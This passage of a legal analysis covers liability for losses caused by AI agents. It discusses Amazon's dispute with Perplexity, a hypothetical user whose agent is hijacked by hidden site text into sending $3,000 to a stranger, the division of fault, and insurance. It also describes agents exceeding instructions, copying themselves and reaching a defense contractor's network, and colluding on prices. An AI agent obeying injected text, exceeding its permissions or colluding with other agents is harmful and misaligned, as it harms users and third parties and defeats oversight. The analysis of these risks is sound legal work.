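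The court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization, ZwillGen notes, or whether a developer could be liable in tort for its agent. A company might still be found to have "accessed" a site if its servers contact the site directly or if it controls its agent more closely. That could matter for agents that browse from a remote computer, as Google's Gemini Spark sometimes does.

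The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The case continues in the trial court without a final judgment.

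### Sending an agent where agents are banned

The August ruling protected users from one theory of hacking liability but left them subject to the site's terms. In a footnote quoted in McCarthy's post, the court said its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. On that wording, the customer who sends the agent is the one in breach.

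On September 20, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a notice that continued access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse of failing to identify itself and apparently storing customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

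The most likely penalty is a closed account, because Amazon's conditions let it terminate accounts and cancel orders at its discretion. A user in a dispute should download her order history before she complains, since she may lose access to it. Amazon is unlikely to sue an individual shopper for damages, because it would have to prove how much her breach had cost it.

Hacking law is a smaller risk for a user who has a valid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to use a computer system does not break the CFAA merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that carried McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The risk would grow if Amazon closed a customer's account and she sent the agent back through another one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016),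 Power Ventures' continued access became unlawful after Facebook expressly told it to stop.

Breaking a site's ban on agents can also weaken the user's own claims. If hidden text on the site hijacks her agent, its operator can argue that it had told agents to stay away and owed them no protection, much as a landowner owes less to a trespasser than to a guest. The breach should matter much less if a shop takes her money and never delivers the goods, because the ban has little to do with its promise to deliver. Her statutory rights against her card issuer do not depend on the shop's terms, just as a bank's ban on agents does not decide who pays for a disputed transfer.

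The developer may also blame her for sending the agent to a site that bans it. She has a good reply if the developer knew about the ban and she did not. Amazon, for example, had told both Perplexity and Meta that it didn't want their agents in its store. A developer that keeps letting its agent use a site after such a refusal, without warning users, may be withholding information that would have affected their choice. But if the site sues the developer, an indemnity clause like Anthropic's or Microsoft's could let the developer try to recover its costs from her.

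### The attacker and Ana's $3,000

Whoever planted the hidden text in Case 2 is liable to Ana for fraud and for taking her money. Section 230 doesn't protect the attacker, because it covers only information that someone else provided. A civil claim like hers would be harder to bring under the CFAA, which normally requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The statute defines loss mainly as costs such as investigating and repairing the damage, so her stolen $3,000 might not count.

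Her harder problem is finding someone who can pay. The attacker may live abroad, and may have used a false name and moved the money through several accounts within hours. American courts often let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from the site and the receiving bank, but the lawyer's bill could exceed $3,000. The records may lead only to a "money mule", someone who lent out an account and has already passed the money on. Ana could sue the mule, but the mule may have nothing left. If police catch the attacker, a criminal court can order repayment, but usually long after she needed the money.

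She should still report the theft to the police and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center the same day, because a bank can sometimes freeze money that has not yet left the recipient's account. The report also supports her statement to her own bank that a stranger caused the transfer.

If the site's owner wrote the hidden text, the site is worth suing, because a business that can be identified and has assets is a far better defendant than an anonymous thief. If the text was in a stranger's review, section 230 would probably defeat her claim in the United States. In the EU she would have to prove that the site had ignored an earlier warning and that national law gave her a claim. Her bank is therefore still the most promising source of repayment. If the transfer counts as unauthorized and she reported it in time, the bank owes her all but $50.

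## Dividing a loss among several parties

Ana's $3,000 loss in Case 2 had several causes. An attacker wrote the hidden text, a site displayed it, the model followed it, the harness let the payment go through, and Ana had given the agent her bank login. If her bank refuses to repay her, she may have claims against several of these parties. American courts first decide whose conduct legally caused the loss, and a jury then assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. State law determines whether Ana can collect everything from one party or only each party's share.

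Percentages of fault matter mainly in negligence and product liability claims, and only if Ana gets past the economic loss rule, which is a serious obstacle when the loss is stolen money. They do not apply to a claim against the bank under Regulation E, where carelessness does not raise the customer's share.

### Several causes of one loss

More than one party's fault can count as a cause, because the usual test is whether the loss would have happened without it. Ana would have kept her money if either the harness had required approval for payments to new recipients or the model had ignored the hidden text, so neither company can avoid liability by blaming the other.

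A careless party is not liable at all if a later act, called a superseding cause, breaks the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. The later act must be outside the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a street excavation, where he hit a worker. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable for failing to put up a proper barrier. Such a barrier is meant to keep cars out, so it didn't matter that nobody would have predicted the seizure.

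Two years earlier, in *Ventricelli v. Kinney*, the same court had excused a company that rented out a car with a faulty trunk lid. The customer was standing behind the parked car because of the lid when another driver hit him. The court reasoned that he could just as well have been standing there to load the trunk.

A hijacking is much closer to the excavation. Approval for new recipients is meant to stop payments the user never wanted, so an attacker who causes one does not break the chain of causation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a company need only foresee the kind of harm, not how it will come about. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in well-publicized incidents, so on this view an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that a careful company plans for. But if Ana's agent books the wrong week in Lisbon and a thief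 steals her phone there, the case is like the trunk lid, and the developer is not responsible for the theft even though the agent's mistake is why she was there that week.

Ana's own carelessness rarely breaks the chain. If she approved the payment without reading the screen, a court would normally reduce her award.

It may also be unclear which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a user who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents connected the house to a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that its agent approved the connection. PYMNTS reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also expects chains of agents from different vendors to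 make responsibility much harder to assign.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. If Ana runs agents from two companies and cannot tell which one transferred her money, she could ask a court to put the same burden on the companies. She would have to show that both companies were careless, which is difficult if only one of the agents misbehaved.

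### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts says that some AI developers had tried the defense that their AI acted autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reports that none had won with it and gives Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, wanted to settle the point early. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

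The tech industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence of other people's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The injured person still has to prove the whole case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) points out.

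Under the amendment, a developer may not argue that the model acted by itself, but it may still make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Developers will probably rely on this argument, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that systems that learn can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers foresee. The obvious response is Blycha and colleagues' point about well-publicized incidents.

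The statute most clearly affects the division of fault. An AI system is not a person or entity, so a jury should not assign it a share, and the shares of the people and companies must add up to 100 percent. The ban on blaming the AI also applies to users, since they "used" it. If Ana's agent harms a neighbor who then sues her, she can't blame the agent either.

### How the user's own fault reduces her claim

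California courts used to award nothing to an injured person who had been even slightly careless. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the state's supreme court replaced that rule with comparative fault, under which the court reduces the award by the injured person's percentage of fault. Most states now use some version of this rule, but many also bar the claim if the injured person's share is too large. The table applies three versions to Ana's $3,000 at two assumed levels of fault on her part.

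| Rule | Examples | Ana 10% at fault | Ana 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her share reduces the award, however large it is | California, New York | $2,700 | $1,350 |
| Her share reduces the award, and a share above 50% bars it | Texas, Florida | $2,700 | Nothing |
| Any fault that contributed to the loss bars the award | Maryland, Virginia | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer will argue that Ana was careless because she broke her bank's rules by sharing her login, turned off approvals, or ignored an alert on her phone. Those arguments are reasonable if the facts support them. Giving the agent a task is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because the company sold the agent for that purpose.

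California also applies comparative fault to strict product liability, under *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). American courts generally don't apply it to breach of contract. If the developer had promised that the agent would never pay a new recipient without asking Ana, her carelessness would not reduce her damages, except for losses she could reasonably have avoided afterward.

### Collecting the money

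Under joint and several liability, each party at fault owes the injured person the whole award, and she can collect it from whichever one can pay. Under proportionate liability, which American lawyers call several liability, each owes only its own percentage. The two rules differ in who bears the risk that a party at fault has no money or has disappeared.

California and New York generally keep joint and several liability for financial losses. Florida has mostly abolished it, and Texas applies it only to a defendant more than 50% at fault. Courts in the United Kingdom generally apply it, as does the EU's new product liability directive. Australian states use proportionate liability for many claims over financial loss.

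A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other responsible parties, which is called contribution. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager hurt in a race sued the organizers, who wanted his parents to bear part of the loss for supervising him badly. The California Supreme Court let the organizers seek a share from the parents in proportion to fault, but it did not reduce what the organizers owed the teenager.

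Companies often promise in their contracts to indemnify each other. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and then a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. The injured person can usually ignore that dispute, because contracts between companies do not bind her.

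When the user herself gave the indemnity, the problem is harder. Suppose the site compensates Ana and then claims contribution from the harness developer, whose terms require her to cover claims related to her use of the agent. Read literally, those terms would make Ana reimburse the developer for its contribution to her own compensation. A court would probably refuse to enforce them that way.

In California, a defendant that settles in good faith no longer faces contribution claims from the other defendants, and the settlement amount reduces the injured person's claim against them. If Ana's award would have been $2,700 and the site settles early for $200, the other two companies owe her $2,500 between them.

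### Ana's $3,000 divided

The following percentages are assumptions, and a real jury could choose very different ones.

- Ana, 10%: she had turned off the agent's approval step for small payments and never turned it back on.
- Harness developer, 50%: its agent could pay a new recipient without asking.
- Model provider, 25%: its model followed an instruction that a stranger had written.
- Site, 15%: it ignored an earlier warning about the hidden text.

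The example also assumes that section 230 does not protect the site, that the bank has paid nothing, and that nobody can find the attacker. The table shows how much of the loss each party bears after any contribution.

| Situation | Rule | Ana | Harness developer | Model provider | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | Either | $300 | $1,500 | $750 | $450 |
| The site cannot pay | Joint and several | $300 | $1,800 | $900 | $0 |
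| | Proportionate | $750 | $1,500 | $750 | $0 |
| Terms limit the harness developer to $100 | Joint and several | $300 | $100 | $1,625 | $975 |
| | Proportionate | $1,700 | $100 | $750 | $450 |

When the site cannot pay its $450 share, joint and several liability divides that amount between the two solvent companies in proportion to their fault, two to one. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law, would also assign part of it to a careless claimant. Ana would then bear about $53 of the site's share, or $353 in all.

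Under joint and several liability, the model provider and the site pay for the harness developer's cap even though they never agreed to it. This is because a defendant can usually get contribution only from someone who is liable to the injured person, and only up to the extent of that liability. The California Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a statutory cap in *Western Steamship Lines v. San Pedro Peninsula Hospital* (1994). The two companies could argue that Ana accepted the cap and should bear its cost herself, which would leave her with what she would recover under proportionate liability, even in California. That seems fairer if the cap is valid, since companies shouldn't pay for the terms of a contract they didn't agree to. If the harness developer's terms also protect its suppliers, and section 230 protects the site after all, Ana may collect only $100.

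The state's rule matters much more when the jury also assigns fault to the attacker. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury gave 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a bar's customer, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. If a jury gave Ana's attacker 60% and divided the other 40% in the same ratio as before, her share would fall to 4%. Under joint and several liability, she could collect $2,880 from the companies. Under proportionate liability, she could collect only $1,080, because nobody can collect the attacker's $1,800. Florida uses proportionate shares but avoids that result, because its supreme court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a stranger had shot a Wal-Mart shopper, that juries should not divide fault between a careless business and a deliberate criminal.

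These disputes can cost more than the amount lost. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of AB 316 puts the staff cost of one eight-hour court day at about $10,500, more than three times what Ana lost. For ordinary consumer losses, a simple rule fixed in advance would probably do more good than calculating each party's share accurately.

### Who should pay

No one has settled what the rule for dividing a loss should be. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that at a June 2026 hearing, Representative Bill Foster worried about whether there was enough legal certainty for payments that go "off the rails" because of an agent. Wagman suggests giving the loss to the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, a test the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

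Wagman cites the card industry's move to chip cards as a precedent. Certain counterfeit-fraud losses fell on whichever party had not adopted the new technology, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. This worked partly because anyone could check whether a terminal read chips. It is much harder to check whether an agent had adequate safeguards.

**The user.** The argument for making the user bear part of the loss is that she chose to delegate, benefits from the convenience, and is the only person who knows what she wants. If somebody else always paid, she would have little reason to word her instructions carefully. This argument is persuasive when instructions are vague, since adding "changeable only" to a request takes little effort. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes an agent that is told to maximize investment yield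 and picks a strategy with substantial legal risk. Its owner could have ruled that out in a sentence if she had thought of it.

The argument is weak for hijacking, because a user can't see the hidden text that hijacks the agent and can prevent the loss only by watching the agent. If a hijacker succeeds in one transfer out of 10,000 and takes $3,000, the average loss is 30 cents per transfer. At the $18 an hour assumed for the deleted folder, five minutes of watching costs Ana $1.50, while a ten-second confirmation of each new recipient costs 5 cents. Even if the confirmation caught only half of the thefts, it would save 15 cents per transfer, three times what it costs. Ana would have to confirm each new recipient, but only the companies can build that step into the agent.

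The harness developer decides what the agent can reach and when it must ask permission, and one change to its product protects every user. This supports the view of the New York enforcement attorney who said in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. According to PYMNTS, a shopping task can give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires, a fault the developer could reduce.

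Developers can object that they would pass the cost on, so careful users would subsidize careless ones, and that small developers could not afford the risk. Nearly all insurance and refund rules involve such a subsidy. The developers' better objection is that the parties will dispute whether the agent exceeded its instructions. This supports a narrower rule, under which the developer pays when the agent breaks a limit that the user set in a field provided for it. In Ana's Case 1, a $400 limit in such a field would settle that dispute.

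Only the model provider can train the model to tell its user's words from a stranger's more reliably, and that improvement would reach every product built on the model. Few companies train leading models, so a court or regulator would also have fewer defendants to deal with.

But the provider does not know whether a given harness connects its model to a bank account or a recipe book. If it had to pay for every loss, it would in effect be insuring other companies' designs, and it might respond by refusing small customers. The prevention test supports holding the provider liable for faults that recur across many harnesses, such as the model ignoring a plain "do not send". For a payment like Ana's, a confirmation step in the harness is cheaper and more reliable than any training now available.

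A large bank can spread losses over millions of customers. It can also see when a payment is going to a new account that has just received similar sums from strangers. Briefly holding such transfers would stop many thefts, regardless of how the agent failed.

Banks reply that they can see what the agent spent but not what the customer allowed. If they had to cover losses caused by other companies' software, they would have even more reason to block it. Spreading a loss does not prevent it, and a developer with millions of users can spread losses as well as a bank can. A merchant that received an ordinary ticket order had no inexpensive way to prevent the mistake. The case for making banks pay is therefore strong for suspicious transfers and weak for unwanted purchases. The law could also set a fixed split. Britain already makes the sending and receiving institutions share the cost of many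 scam refunds equally.

### Proposals from legal scholars

Scholars have proposed larger changes, mostly to address harm to third parties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents, only five of which used legal analysis.

One of the five, Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), proposes strict liability by analogy with employers. An employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lior would treat an AI system the same way, which avoids having to ask what the developer could have foreseen. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk, a concern that makes strict liability attractive.

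The analogy to employer liability fits poorly when the agent harms its own user. If she counts as the employer, the rule makes her responsible to outsiders but doesn't compensate her for her own loss. It helps her only if the developer counts as the employer, as a moving company does when its workers drop a customer's piano. Treating the developer this way makes more sense for a hosted agent than for one she installed herself. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk.

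Mukherjee and Chang would keep existing law but give courts better evidence for dividing fault. Under their framework, investigators examine three observable features of an AI system. Its pursuit of a goal stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care its makers took. Investigators then graph how each person, company and program contributed, and trace responsibility back to human choices.

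For Ana's transfer, the graph would show where the agent stopped pursuing her task and started pursuing the attacker's, and whether any safeguard stood between the hidden text and the bank. This would help a jury explain its percentages, but the jury would still have to choose them, since two experts could agree on the whole graph and still differ on whether the missing approval step deserves 50% or 30% of the blame. The analysis would also cost too much for a $3,000 dispute. The article's five case studies, which include a car collision and a price-fixing cartel, involve much larger stakes.

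Mukherjee and Chang also recall a Roman rule that is relevant to agents with their own accounts. Masters could let an enslaved person manage a fund called the *peculium*. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but creditors in other dealings connected with the fund could claim only up to its value.

Arbel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI called an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and pay damages. A digital certificate would mark each of its acts, so an injured person would know which company to sue and who owned it. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to take care because damages would use up the money and computing power the agents need for their goals. They doubt that enough people would adopt the form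 voluntarily, and they discuss requiring it by law.

An A-corp would make it much easier to find a defendant, but suing one with only $50 in its account would recover little. To help someone like Ana, the proposal would have to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Ownership also matters. If Ana owned the A-corp that ran her agent, she would be suing her own company, and if the developer owned it, the developer might use it to shield its other assets from her claim.

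*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) instead proposes preventing the harm by designing agents to refuse illegal acts, even when a user or developer orders them. This would mainly protect other people from users. It would not have stopped Ana's flight purchase, because buying an expensive ticket is legal, and it would have stopped her transfer only if the agent had recognized the theft. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent under a legally responsible person and checking each act against machine-readable legal rules as it happens. A rule against paying unregistered recipients could have blocked Ana's transfer. Governments would first have to build the registry.

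### Insurance

Ana's existing insurance will probably not help much. Federal deposit insurance covers bank failure, not theft from her account. A standard American homeowner's policy typically pays up to $500 for unauthorized use of a card or access device, but it excludes use by someone she entrusted with it. That exclusion raises the same question as the exception in Regulation E, with less money at stake. Some insurers sell personal cyber coverage that includes online fraud. Some of these policies require that the criminal deceived the customer herself, so a buyer should check whether a policy covers payments made by her AI agent.

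Companies' insurance policies have gaps too. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, but the standard American form has long excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property, so a policy that uses it would probably not pay for deleted photographs. Professional liability and cyber policies cover more financial losses, but some insurers have started to exclude AI from these as well. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion in 2025 for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion still owes the same damages, but a small one is less likely to be able to pay them.

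Insurers mainly fear that many losses will happen at once. A weakness in a widely used model could empty thousands of accounts in one afternoon, whereas a driver's mistake damages a few cars.

Other insurers have started to sell coverage for AI errors, mostly to companies that build or use the software. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering coverage for AI that performs worse than expected, for example a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A policy like that might not pay for a single bad purchase by an agent that was working as well as usual. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, tests agents against its own safety standard and offers coverage to those that pass. The testing could help people who never buy a policy, because a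 developer would have to add safeguards to get insured.

Wagman argues that once the law assigns a risk to someone, insurers can price it. On the assumed figures above, a developer that had to refund every hijacked transfer would pay an average of 30 cents per transfer, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If a confirmation step halved the thefts, the average would fall to 15 cents.
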